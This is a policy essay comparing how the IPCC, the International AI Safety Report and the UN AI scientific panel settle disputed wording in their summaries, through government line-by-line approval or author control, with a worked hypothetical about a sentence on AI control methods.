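# Who Has the Last Word on the Summary: Government Approval and Author Control in International AI Assessments

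## Why the wording of a summary is worth fighting over

An international scientific assessment is a report for governments in which experts from many countries summarise the published research on a question and judge how strong it is. The experts do no new research, and by convention they describe policy options without recommending one. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which relies on hundreds of volunteer authors and thousands of expert reviewers (IPCC, 2021, *What is the IPCC?*). Since 2024 two newer bodies have published assessments of artificial intelligence.

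Such reports are very long. *The effectiveness of the IPCC communication* (Painter, 2015) reports that a single volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment, on the impacts of climate change, involved 308 scientists from 70 countries and more than 50,000 comments on the text. The authors therefore condense the full chapters, known as the underlying report, into a short document of the main findings for governments, which the IPCC calls the summary for policymakers. Unusually, government delegates meet with the authors to finish the IPCC's summary and must agree by consensus on each sentence, a process called line-by-line approval. The AI bodies use author control, in which the writers or their chair decide the final wording and governments can at most comment.

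### Who reads what, and what they repeat

Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, reports that authors who draft the IPCC's summaries think that in most cases only reviewers, peers and students of the field read an entire chapter. In its report of an expert meeting on communication, the IPCC calls the summary the part that gets most attention from non-specialists. Painter interviewed 30 users of the fifth assessment, nearly all of them British, and found that journalists and campaign groups mostly worked from the summaries. One likely reason is that the full text of two of the three volumes came out a couple of days after the summary, too late for launch-day stories.

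Each summary in the fifth assessment ran to over 30 pages, and many of Painter's interviewees asked for a two-page summary of the summary. In *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016) scored the summaries and the press coverage of their launches for readability, using a formula that penalises long sentences and complex words. Higher scores mean easier text, and the summaries averaged 20 while tabloid articles averaged 50.

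None of this evidence comes from counting readers. Painter chose people who already knew the reports, and Barkemeyer and colleagues state as a premise that the summary is the most widely read part. For AI, a cruder indicator is which parts of a report are translated. On its page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the UN offers the executive summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French, so a delegate who works in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish gets only the summary. The British government likewise added translations of the executive summary in five languages to its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

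Other people then repeat the summary. Hughes traces the IPCC's sentences and figures into ministers' speeches, press coverage and the reports of governments and campaign groups, and from there into the UN climate negotiations, where delegates use them to support national positions. News agencies work from even shorter texts. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), published within a day of the UN panel's first report, took its account of the findings largely from the press release.

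In one well-documented case, a finding reached a negotiation without relying on a summary. Hughes recounts a 2017 study by Lahn and Sundqvist of the "Bali Box", a figure in the IPCC's 2007 volume on mitigation that quantified how developed and developing countries might share emission cuts. Although the figure was on page 776, inside a chapter, negotiators took it into the climate talks in Bali and argued over it. They eventually rejected the approach. Determined readers can find a useful number anywhere in a report, so the summary matters for those who won't search the chapters.

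Governments recognized early that the wording mattered. When they met in 1990 to settle the texts of the IPCC's first assessment, the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture, and the Brazilians brought a new study to contest the draft's claims about tropical deforestation. The final session ran a day past schedule and ended at four in the morning.

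AI has no counterpart to the climate treaty talks. The nearest thing is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum with no power to regulate, so for now governments have fewer forums in which to use a sentence from an AI summary than one from a climate summary.

### The three bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. By its own count it has 195 member governments, though Pulver reported in January 2026 that the United States would leave (*Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*). The members make formal decisions together in a meeting called the plenary. Three working groups of scientists cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting it. Every five to seven years, each group produces one volume of an assessment report with its own summary, and a synthesis report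 draws the volumes together. The sixth assessment came out between 2021 and 2023, and authors are now drafting the seventh. The IPCC also publishes special reports on single topics and methodology reports on counting emissions.

The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) grew out of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report has no member states, but governments and international organisations nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) lists over 30 nominating countries and organisations, including China, India and Saudi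 Arabia but not the United States. Bengio leads the team of more than 30 people who write the text. The second report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of their capabilities.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the Secretary-General proposed them from more than 2,600 applicants and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with no more than two of any nationality. The panel must report every year to the Global Dialogue and may also publish thematic briefs, but it does not cover military uses of AI. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due for the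 May 2027 Dialogue. The UN states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two AI bodies are not independent tests of author control.

### A choice between two risks

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that an assessment can lose its scientific credibility if governments are too involved, and that its findings can become irrelevant to governments if it is completely isolated from them. The same dilemma applies to the wording of a summary, because governments may feel bound by a text they approve but can weaken it before approving it. Leaving control with the authors lets them speak freely, though governments may then ignore them.

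People tend to repeat as settled fact that approving a summary commits governments to its findings. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), told readers that once governments have adopted an IPCC summary, all of them recognise its findings as a basis of fact. That is a claim about how governments behave, and it could be false. "Recognise" might mean only that a delegation did not object in the room. It might also mean that a minister cites the finding at home or that a negotiator stops disputing it, either of which is a bigger concession. The American case suggests that approval commits governments only so far. The United States joined the consensus on the summaries of the sixth assessment, but that did not stop a later administration from announcing that it was leaving the IPCC altogether.

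The other parts of the bargain are just as uncertain. Hughes observes that IPCC authors judge whether a proposed revision still fits the underlying report, but that sentences sometimes become vaguer or disappear anyway. How often this happens and how much it matters are empirical questions. Authors in sole control might also soften a text themselves if they want governments to read the next one. A report can also get governments' attention without having them approve its summary. According to the British government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, members of the Expert Advisory Panel are to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

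### Legitimacy, candour and uptake

A process is legitimate if governments and publics accept that it was fair and entitled to speak for them. This depends on their judgment, so no rulebook can establish it. Oweke says that governments grant legitimacy to institutions they perceive as responsive to their priorities and representative of different national contexts. The best evidence is whether a government that dislikes a finding disputes the finding itself or the body's right to make it. Surveys of the public would help, as would a record of which countries nominate experts and send delegates. Broad membership, which all three bodies advertise, is weaker evidence because a country can have a national on a panel and still reject its conclusions.

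A summary is candid if it states what the evidence supports, including what some governments would prefer to leave out. Researchers can test this by comparing the authors' draft with the approved text, and both with the chapters. If a sentence became vaguer and the chapters supported the sharper version, the summary lost candour. A change alone proves little, since a delegate may have caught a mistake or asked for a clearer phrase. Tone is also a poor guide. Barkemeyer and colleagues found that press coverage, especially in tabloids, was more pessimistic than the summaries, but a summary in flat language can still be complete.

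When authors control the summary, there may be no government edits to examine. In that case, readers can only compare the summary with the chapters it summarises or with the judgement of outside experts. Comparing it with expert judgement is difficult in AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess, and experts who interpret thin evidence differently will also disagree about what a candid summary would contain.

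Uptake means that governments and negotiators use the findings. Formal endorsement is weak evidence of uptake, because a government can endorse a document and never use it. Better evidence is a finding in a law, national plan or negotiating text that someone can trace back to the assessment, as Lahn and Sundqvist did with the Bali Box. Few people have tried to do this. In 2015, Painter found that the IPCC's communications staff had only one measure, a tally of media mentions sorted into good, bad and neutral. He proposed that the IPCC, or an outside organisation, track formal uptake by governments and test the reports on selected groups of policymakers. Even a good trace doesn't prove that the report caused a policy, since the government might have adopted the same policy without it.

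### Influence that does not run through the wording

Governments can shape an assessment without editing its text. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, governments in the IPCC agree on the scope, elect the scientific leaders and nominate authors. This process draws authors unevenly from different countries. Hughes calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third.

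Governments also control the IPCC's budget and schedule, and in 2026 they fought over both. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that at the IPCC's October meeting in Addis Ababa, countries failed for the sixth time running to agree when the seventh assessment should appear, and also failed to agree a budget. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation after the UN's 2028 stocktake of climate action. Advocates of delay say that some developing countries need more time to examine the science. In December, according to AFP in Boursorama's *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*, governments settled on a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs, after a few of them had sought a partial budget that would have limited the work. They postponed the decision on the schedule to a meeting in Singapore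 in March 2027. The timing matters even though this dispute changed no summary's wording, because a report published after the stocktake cannot inform it.

Author control does not remove these means of influence. Britain chose the chair of the AI Safety Report and supplies much of its secretariat. Its statement that neither government nor industry influenced the content covers what the writers wrote, not the choice of chair. The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN AI panel and set its mandate. Companies also have a stake, and Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

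The IPCC and the AI bodies differ in who settles the wording, but also in who picks the authors, who pays, how long a report takes and which negotiation it informs. If governments treat IPCC and AI reports differently, the wording rule is only one possible explanation.

### The evidence that exists

Six kinds of evidence, of uneven quality, bear on the choice between government approval and author control. The written rules of each body establish who may settle a disputed sentence, but not how people use that power. Theory, mostly about vetoes, ownership and trust, gives reasons to expect approval to help or to hurt, and has to be checked against cases. Comparisons of drafts with approved texts come closest to measuring what approval does, but most of them cover climate and environmental assessments. Accounts from observers and participants in approval meetings help explain why a sentence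 changed, which a comparison of two texts cannot do. Comparisons between bodies, including some that never required approval, add a wider range of cases, but those cases differ in many ways. The AI record is the most direct evidence for AI and also the thinnest. It consists of an interim report, two full reports and one preliminary report, all published since May 2024 by bodies that use author control. None of them has gone through line-by-line approval, so its effect on an AI assessment has to be inferred from other fields.

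## What the written rules say: how a disputed sentence is settled in each body

All three bodies circulate drafts, collect comments and look for agreement, but they differ in what happens when somebody still objects at the end. In the IPCC, the objector is a member government, and the meeting has to deal with its objection before it can finish. In the AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel, the objector is an individual expert, and the others can publish without that person's agreement. Several of the most important steps, in the IPCC as well as in the newer bodies, are not in the written rules and rest on custom or on a spoken account.

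### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC's procedure for reports is in Appendix A to the principles governing its work. The IPCC (2013) amended the appendix in October 2013 and still referred readers to that version in a fact sheet revised in January 2024. Under that version, governments can endorse a text in three ways, whose names are easy to confuse.

Approval is the strictest procedure and applies line by line to summaries. Adoption works section by section and applies mainly to the longer part of a synthesis report. Acceptance covers the full chapters. Delegates agree that a volume gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced" view of its subject without going through each sentence, and the cover must state that governments have not approved it in detail.

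Within a single volume, therefore, the lead authors are responsible for the content of the chapters, subject to acceptance, while governments have agreed to every sentence of the summary. By contrast, neither the published rules of the AI Safety Report nor the resolution that created the UN AI panel provides a separate procedure for an executive summary, so whoever controls the report also controls its summary.

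### From first draft to plenary

The co-chairs of each IPCC working group are responsible for drafting its summary, and they should do so while the authors are still writing the chapters. Review then takes place in three rounds. First, outside experts comment on a draft of the chapters, normally for eight weeks, and governments receive it only for information. Next, governments and experts both comment on a revised draft of the chapters and a first draft of the summary. Each government sends a single integrated set of comments, so its ministries have to settle any disagreements beforehand. After another revision, governments alone comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.

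The IPCC (2011) wrote this last round into the rules at a meeting in Kampala to clarify what it was already doing. The round gives authors advance notice of many objections, so they can prepare alternative wording before the delegates arrive.

The IPCC keeps drafts confidential until governments have accepted the report, then publishes them with the review comments and the authors' replies. The publication rule does not cover what delegates say in the final meeting, so the published record is least complete for the stage where governments have the most power.

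That meeting is a plenary session of the working group, open to all member governments, with authors present. The delegates go through the summary until they agree on every line. When a passage is hard to settle, the chairs can send it to a contact group, a smaller side meeting that looks for wording the plenary will accept. Much of the consensus is reached in these groups, but the IPCC leaves their use largely to the chairs. In 2011 a member of the task group revising the procedures suggested that chairs should set up contact groups promptly. The other members agreed that promptness mattered but did not think a new rule would make chairs act sooner.

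The task group also considered having the plenary approve the press release for a summary, but decided that this was not feasible. Governments therefore approve every line of the summary but not the shorter press release that many journalists work from.

After a working group approves a summary, it goes to the Panel, the IPCC's full membership, for formal acceptance. The Panel can note substantial disagreements, but it cannot change the wording, because every government was free to attend the working group's session. A government that stayed away, or that gave in during the session, cannot edit the sentence later.

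For synthesis reports, the Panel itself provisionally approves the summary line by line and then reviews the longer report section by section. If the two conflict, the authors revise the longer report and return it to the Panel. Appendix A allows five to seven working days for this, assuming a summary of five to ten pages and a longer report of 30 to 50.

### What the authors can refuse

Hughes observed that IPCC authors judge whether a proposed revision still fits the chapters. This can work as a veto, but Appendix A does not explicitly give authors one. Under its approval provisions, the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, "should be consulted" so that the summary is fully consistent with the main report.

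The authors' power comes mostly from the definition of approval. By approving a summary, a working group declares it consistent with the factual material in the chapters. If the authors say that a proposed sentence contradicts a chapter, a delegation that insists on the sentence is asking every other government to declare something untrue. The IPCC makes the stronger claim in its fact sheet that the authors' participation keeps every change consistent with the chapters and scientifically robust. This is the IPCC's description of its own process, and testing it requires comparing drafts with approved texts.

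Authors who apply the test perfectly can reject a new claim that the chapters do not support, but they still have a weaker case against omissions and vague wording. A summary that leaves out a finding does not contradict the chapters. The requirement to be comprehensive and balanced would help authors oppose omissions, but it belongs to the definition of acceptance, which applies to the chapters. Similarly, if a chapter shows that a risk is high, a sentence saying only that the risk exists is consistent with it.

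Deleting a sentence from the draft requires consensus, just as changing it does. Authors take no part in that consensus, so to save an awkward finding they need at least one government delegation willing to defend it. Appendix A does not specify whether the sentence stays in if the two sides are still deadlocked when time runs out.

Changes to the summary can then lead to changes in the chapters. After a working group has accepted a volume, authors may correct grammar and make minor editorial changes, but any other change must be necessary for consistency with the summary. They must list these changes in writing for the Panel. The rule prevents the IPCC from publishing a volume that contradicts itself and stops authors from using the chapters to reverse what governments agreed. But it can mislead anyone who measures candour by comparing the published summary with the published chapters, because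 the two may agree where they did not before the meeting. To see what changed, they need the authors' list or the earlier draft.

### When one government still disagrees

Appendix A refers to Principle 10 of the IPCC's general principles for the rule on deadlock. Principle 10 commits members to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" (IPCC, 2013). If the meeting judges consensus impossible on a question of procedure, the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization apply. If members cannot agree on approving a report, they must explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded. Differences over scientific, technical or socio-economic matters belong in the document itself, while those over policy or procedure belong in the report of the session, which far fewer people are likely to read.

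Under Principle 10, a lone government does not have an absolute veto. The meeting decides whether consensus is possible, so the other governments can conclude that it isn't, keep the sentence and record the objection. They did this at least twice in the 2007 summary on mitigation, in footnotes that the IPCC's current chair, Jim Skea, reproduces in *Aspiring to consensus* (2025). One is attached to the statement that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 16% in 2005, at carbon prices of up to 50 dollars a tonne. It reads in full: "Austria could not agree with this statement." The other records that Tuvalu had difficulties with a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects, because a chapter stated that costs rose significantly once the value of other land uses was included.

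Tuvalu's dissent note gave a page number, so anyone can check whether the summary had lost a qualification from the chapter. Austria's note gave no reason, so readers learn only that one government disagreed. Principle 10 requires members to explain their differing views but does not require the explanation to appear in the footnote.

Governments can also use a footnote to reach agreement. Skea lists several explanatory footnotes. One defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those produced and used without measures that substantially reduce their emissions, such as capturing 90% or more of the carbon dioxide from a power plant. Another notes that the term "nature-based solutions" is still under debate. Such footnotes let a contested term stay in the text by defining it or indicating that it is unsettled, without naming any dissenting country.

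Saudi Arabia was one of two governments that put longer reservations on record in 2018 about the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. It made a statement of "substantial disagreement" a condition of its acceptance. It objected to references to countries' emissions pledges, which it considered outside the report's agreed scope. This dispute was mainly about mandate, and under Principle 10 such disputes belong in the report of the session.

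In its statement, the United States noted that governments accept the chapters without agreeing to their contents, and that approving the summary signifies that it is consistent with those chapters. It concluded that its approval did not endorse all the summary's findings. Appendix A supports this argument, because it defines approval by discussion, agreement and consistency. Diplomats seem to expect more from approval. According to *Governmental Approval*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, people generally expect that nobody can question approved statements in other multilateral forums, especially the UN climate talks. If approval does bind governments in that way, it does so through a diplomatic norm, because the definition contains no such commitment.

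### The AI Safety Report: the Chair decides

The IPCC itself uses something close to author control for one minor type of document, the technical paper. Governments comment twice on a draft, and the lead authors then finalise it in consultation with the Bureau, the IPCC's elected leadership. If the Bureau thinks it necessary, the authors add a footnote setting out differing views that governments raised in their last round of comments. Each paper must state at the beginning that the Panel has not considered it for acceptance or approval.

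The AI Safety Report's original rules are in the UK government's 33-paragraph *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give one person, the Chair, final authority over the scope of the report, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". The Chair takes advice from the Expert Advisory Panel, which originally consisted of nominees from the countries at the Bletchley summit and one from the UN. The panel should meet at least twice during the development of each report, with the Chair presiding, and give feedback on drafts.

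In a dispute over the AI Safety Report, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisers to a consensus. If that fails after the panel has met, the Chair makes a final decision on the substance. The advisers then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. An IPCC technical paper carries a dissent note only if the Bureau considers one necessary, so on this point an adviser to the AI Safety Report has a stronger right than a government commenting on a technical paper.

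In other respects the advisers had less protection than IPCC reviewers. The British rules called for an open process but did not require the Chair to publish the advisers' comments or explain why he rejected one. The secretariat collated the comments, coordinated the resulting edits and advised the Chair on making the report suitable for a policy audience. These duties did not let it decide the wording, but it handled the text between comment and revision, when small changes are easy to make and outsiders cannot see them.

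These rules covered only the interim and full versions of the first report. The UK government intended to review and update them before any further report, though there is little sign that it published an update. Its page for the *International AI Safety Report*, last updated on 4 July 2025, also covers the second report, but the only change in the page's history since February 2024 is a new list of advisers. The page still describes the option of noting dissenting views.

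The 2026 edition is therefore the best guide to its own procedure. Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content". The Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only". Senior advisers, civil society organisations and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the same consolidated draft. The writers and the Chair considered all this feedback and used it where they thought it appropriate, so a government's nominee on the panel, like a company, could change the wording of a sentence only by persuading them.

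This description refers to joint discretion, whereas the 2024 rules gave the Chair alone the last word. The two are compatible if the writers normally decide together and the Chair resolves any dispute, and the 2026 edition still gives him ultimate responsibility for the report. But only the 2024 rules would settle a disagreement between a lead writer and the Chair over a sentence. The newer description also omits dissent notes. The option may have lapsed, or Bengio and colleagues may have left it out of a short account of the process, so it is uncertain whether advisers had the right to a footnote in the second report, as they did in the first.

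Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. No participant is bound by the report, so a government can reject any sentence in it, even if its nominee spent months commenting on the text.

### The UN AI panel: a majority and a closing statement

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, is the founding document of the UN AI panel. The Assembly asks for one annual "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive summary report", meaning a synthesis of existing research. It does not require separate underlying chapters, but the panel published both an executive summary and a full text for its preliminary report.

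The resolution contains no step at which governments see, amend or approve a draft. Their two formal opportunities to respond are the briefings that the co-chairs give the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views" and the presentation of the annual report at the Global Dialogue. Governments can use a briefing to press for a change of emphasis, as India did on 19 June 2026 when it argued that risks deserved rigorous examination but should not become the panel's sole focus. The Assembly has a stronger means of pressure in a review scheduled for 2027, when it may reconsider the panel's terms of reference. Governments that dislike the reports can then try to change or end the arrangement that produced them.

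The Assembly did not specify how the panel's 40 members should resolve disputes among themselves. As Oweke notes, it left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. In the IPCC and in IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, a plenary of governments sets those rules. The UN panel's control over the wording of its reports therefore includes control over how that wording is decided.

Bengio explained that method at the June briefing. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the record of his remarks, is an automatically generated transcript that carries a warning about errors and at one point gives his name as "Banjo". Its general sense is clear, but it may not give his exact words.

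According to this record, the members formed seven working groups on different themes, and each member could read the drafts and attend the meetings of every group. A volunteer facilitator kept each group on schedule but had no extra say in its discussions. The whole panel met weekly. After a retreat in Madrid in April, members set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent editorial decisions. Any panel member could join its meetings.

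In Madrid they also discussed what to do if one member's disagreement with a conclusion held up the whole report. They agreed that each member would have time at the end to read the complete text and give what Bengio called a "go/no-go". A member who disagreed could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not veto the majority view. Bengio said nobody had used this option for the preliminary report, and that it would remain available.

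Bengio did not specify how large a majority this sign-off rule requires. He spoke of a majority, and elsewhere of a "sufficient majority". Readers would give very different weight to a report backed by a narrow majority of 21 members and one backed by a nearly unanimous panel. He also did not say whether a closing statement would name the dissenting member, give reasons or identify the disputed sentence. He described the rule only for the report, so it is unclear whether it applies to the panel's thematic briefs, which according to Oweke undergo less scientific scrutiny.

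Neither resolution 79/325 nor the UN's *FAQ* contains a written rule that would settle these questions, so Bengio's spoken answer remains the main evidence for how the panel deals with dissent. The members could change the procedure before the 2027 report without a decision by any government.

The schedule helps explain why the UN AI panel could not have just copied the IPCC. The IPCC's three rounds of review take at least 22 weeks unless the IPCC shortens them, with six weeks for the expert round and eight for each of the two rounds that include governments. The UN AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report about 17 weeks later. If an AI assessment had a longer schedule, new research would keep appearing while governments reviewed the draft. In its 2018 statement, the United States complained that IPCC authors had revised chapters after the second draft, in some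 cases with newer literature, without another full review. AI assessment authors would often have to either provoke the same complaint or publish chapters that were already out of date.

### One sentence under three procedures

Suppose a draft summary contains this sentence: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." An objector thinks it is too sweeping, because developers already use several methods to monitor and restrict their systems. The sentence and the events below are invented, and the example applies the IPCC procedure to an imaginary AI assessment.

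Under the IPCC's rules, a government would raise the objection in its written comments on the first draft of the summary. The authors might reply that the chapters cover those methods and find none of them reliable for highly autonomous systems. If the authors kept the sentence, the government could repeat its objection in the final round of written comments and then refuse to agree to it in plenary.

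Suppose a government's delegate proposes, "Reliable methods for retaining control over AI systems are available." The authors can answer that the chapters do not support this, and the other governments could not approve it as consistent with the chapters. The delegate then suggests, "Methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems need further development." This is also true if the chapters are right, so the authors cannot strongly object that it is inconsistent with them. But it leaves out the most important information in the original sentence, that reliable methods do not yet exist.

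Other delegations might refuse the weaker version, and the chairs could send the passage to a contact group. A possible compromise is to keep the original sentence and add a footnote defining "highly autonomous" as able to pursue goals for long periods without human supervision. Everyone might accept this, because the footnote would make clear that the sentence does not cover ordinary chatbots. If a chapter used the term more broadly, its authors would have to revise it to match the footnote and report the change to the Panel.

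If the compromise failed, the delegates could agree to delete the sentence, and the finding would remain only in the chapters. They could also decide that consensus was impossible, keep the original sentence and record the government's view in a footnote, as happened with Austria. The objecting government cannot be sure which outcome it will get. Its bargaining power depends on how much the other governments want to finish without a recorded disagreement, and on how willing it is to appear alone in a footnote.

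In the AI Safety Report, the same objection would come from an adviser the government had nominated. Under the 2024 rules, the adviser would raise it in a meeting of the Expert Advisory Panel. The Chair could accept it and add "for systems more capable than those in use today", or reject it and keep the sentence as it was. He would not need the other advisers' agreement either way, and no rule would require him to show that a softer version was consistent with a chapter. The adviser would then see the near-final text and could ask for a footnote explaining that existing methods deserved more credit. For the 2026 edition, the adviser could make the same argument to the writers and the Chair, but the published description of the process does not guarantee a footnote.

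In the UN AI panel, the objector would be one of the 40 members. She would probably object first in the working group that drafted the sentence, and could then take the matter to the weekly meeting of the whole panel. The other members might change the wording to win her support, though they would not need it. If most members preferred the original wording, it would stay, and she could register her disagreement at the final sign-off in a statement that would appear at the end of the report. Someone who read only the executive summary could miss that statement, whereas an IPCC footnote about a scientific disagreement is in the summary itself.

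Her government would have no part in this. It could raise the general issue at one of the co-chairs' briefings, or dispute the finding at the Global Dialogue after publication, but neither would change the sentence in that year's report.

The table compares the position of each participant when a summary contains a disputed sentence.

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Working group co-chairs, with the authors | A writing team led by the Chair | Panel members, in seven working groups and a small editorial group |
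| Who comments | Experts and governments, then governments alone | Expert Advisory Panel and senior advisers; for the 2026 edition also companies and civil society organisations | Panel members; governments give general views at briefings but have no right to review a draft |
| Who decides the wording | Governments by consensus, after consulting the authors on consistency with the chapters | The Chair under the 2024 rules; the writing team "jointly", under the Chair's leadership, in the 2026 edition | A majority of panel members, by Bengio's account |
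| What a lone objector can do | A government can withhold consensus, bargain over the wording, or have its view recorded if the others keep the sentence | An adviser can try to persuade the Chair and, under the 2024 rules, have a differing view noted in a footnote or appendix | A member can have disagreement stated at the end of the report but cannot veto the text |

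## What theory predicts about vetoes, ownership and trust

A government that can withhold consensus might do so to correct a mistake or to suppress a finding. Authors with full control might write exactly what they think or hold back to avoid a fight. Political scientists and scholars of science policy have given reasons to expect each of these behaviors.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

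Much of this work starts from a framework in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), presented more briefly in a better-known journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). According to the framework, information influences decisions when its users see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time, and credible if it meets the user's standards of scientific adequacy. Legitimacy, as before, depends on whether the user considers the process fair, including to the views of those affected.

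Cash and colleagues argue that each quality has a threshold, and that users may ignore a report that falls below any one of them. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions of little interest to the governments in the biodiversity treaty. Those governments largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years the weak point was legitimacy, because participants from developing countries objected that few of their scientists were involved.

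Readers can disbelieve a candid summary and trust one that omits an important finding. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they judge a summary's credibility by who took part and whether interests seem to have determined the result.

Improving one quality can therefore weaken another. Involving governments makes a summary seem fairer and more relevant to them but can make its science look political, and excluding them does the reverse. Governments disagreed over this trade-off when they negotiated the UN AI panel. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

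The qualities can also reinforce one another. Adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment can supply missing knowledge, raise more relevant questions and give more people a stake in the result.

Cash and colleagues drew on case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, which are very different from 195 governments editing a summary. They do not specify where the thresholds lie, so almost any failure can be explained afterwards as a shortage of one quality. The framework is therefore more useful as a list of ways to fail than as a forecast. In one of the successful cases, in southwest Nebraska, users had a large say but no veto over the scientists' conclusions. Farmers and state managers chose the questions that a model of the local aquifer should answer, and scientists kept responsibility for the modelling and its peer review.

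### What governments might gain from approving a text

Supporters of approval argue that a government that has spent days on a text will find it hard to disown. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents", according to *Governmental Approval*. The argument is plausible, partly because officials have to read the draft closely to prepare a position, so more of them know what it contains. Delegates also let each sentence pass in front of every other government, whose negotiators can bring it up later. This makes a reversal embarrassing, though only if other governments care enough to complain.

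It is less clear that ownership requires a veto. Cash and colleagues expect wider participation to increase ownership, and governments can participate by proposing questions, nominating experts and commenting on drafts. If a reasoned reply to their comments would leave them equally committed, requiring their approval risks making the text less candid for little benefit. But if they feel committed only because they could have blocked the text, an advisory panel cannot produce the same commitment.

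Approval may also improve the writing. *Governmental Approval* reports that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some provide a reality check on abstract statements. Authors can set aside a reader's written comment, but they have to address a delegate's confusion because they need the delegate's agreement. But delegates sometimes benefit from ambiguity. Two governments that disagree may both accept a vague phrase because each can read it its own way, and other readers will learn very little from it.

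A third possible benefit is that negotiators who have all accepted a finding can spend their time on what to do about it. Their acceptance is also informative. When an oil exporter agrees to a sentence about the harm from fossil fuels, other governments learn that it either had no good scientific objection or did not think one worth raising. Likewise, if China and the United States both approved a sentence about the risk of losing control of AI systems, legislators would learn that neither government had an objection it thought worth raising, which they could not learn from the same sentence in an expert report.

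Bayer and Crippa (2024), in *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, give a reason to doubt that the baseline will be very useful. Governments know that authoritative information can limit what they can claim in later negotiations, so those with the most to lose have an incentive to change it before publication, and a finding they have already made harmless will not constrain them.

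### How much one reluctant government can take out

The least enthusiastic party limits what countries can achieve together, according to what the political scientist Arild Underdal called the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, point out that the law is meant for decisions by unanimity, so majority voting or a two-thirds rule would weaken that limit. They also stress the importance of what happens if the parties fail to agree.

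A reluctant government's power over a sentence depends partly on the fallback, meaning what happens to the sentence if talks fail. Suppose that 10 stands for the authors' version, 0 for deletion, and lower numbers in between for weaker versions. Most governments want 10, but one wants 2 and likes a version less the further it is from 2. If the sentence is deleted when talks fail, this government will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from 2 as deletion is, so the others can get a 4 but nothing stronger. If the sentence instead stays at 10 with a footnote recording the objection, the others do not need this government's agreement, and may offer it a small concession only to avoid the footnote. The IPCC's rules leave the fallback unclear, so a reluctant government has less power than in the first case and more than in the second.

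A sentence is also less likely to pass untouched when more governments can object to it, even if each one rarely does. Suppose that each of 195 governments independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence. The probability that none objects is 0.99^195, or about 14%. If each has only a 0.1% chance of objecting, the probability rises to 0.999^195, or about 82%. A sentence has an even chance of passing untouched only if the average government objects to no more than about one sentence in 280.

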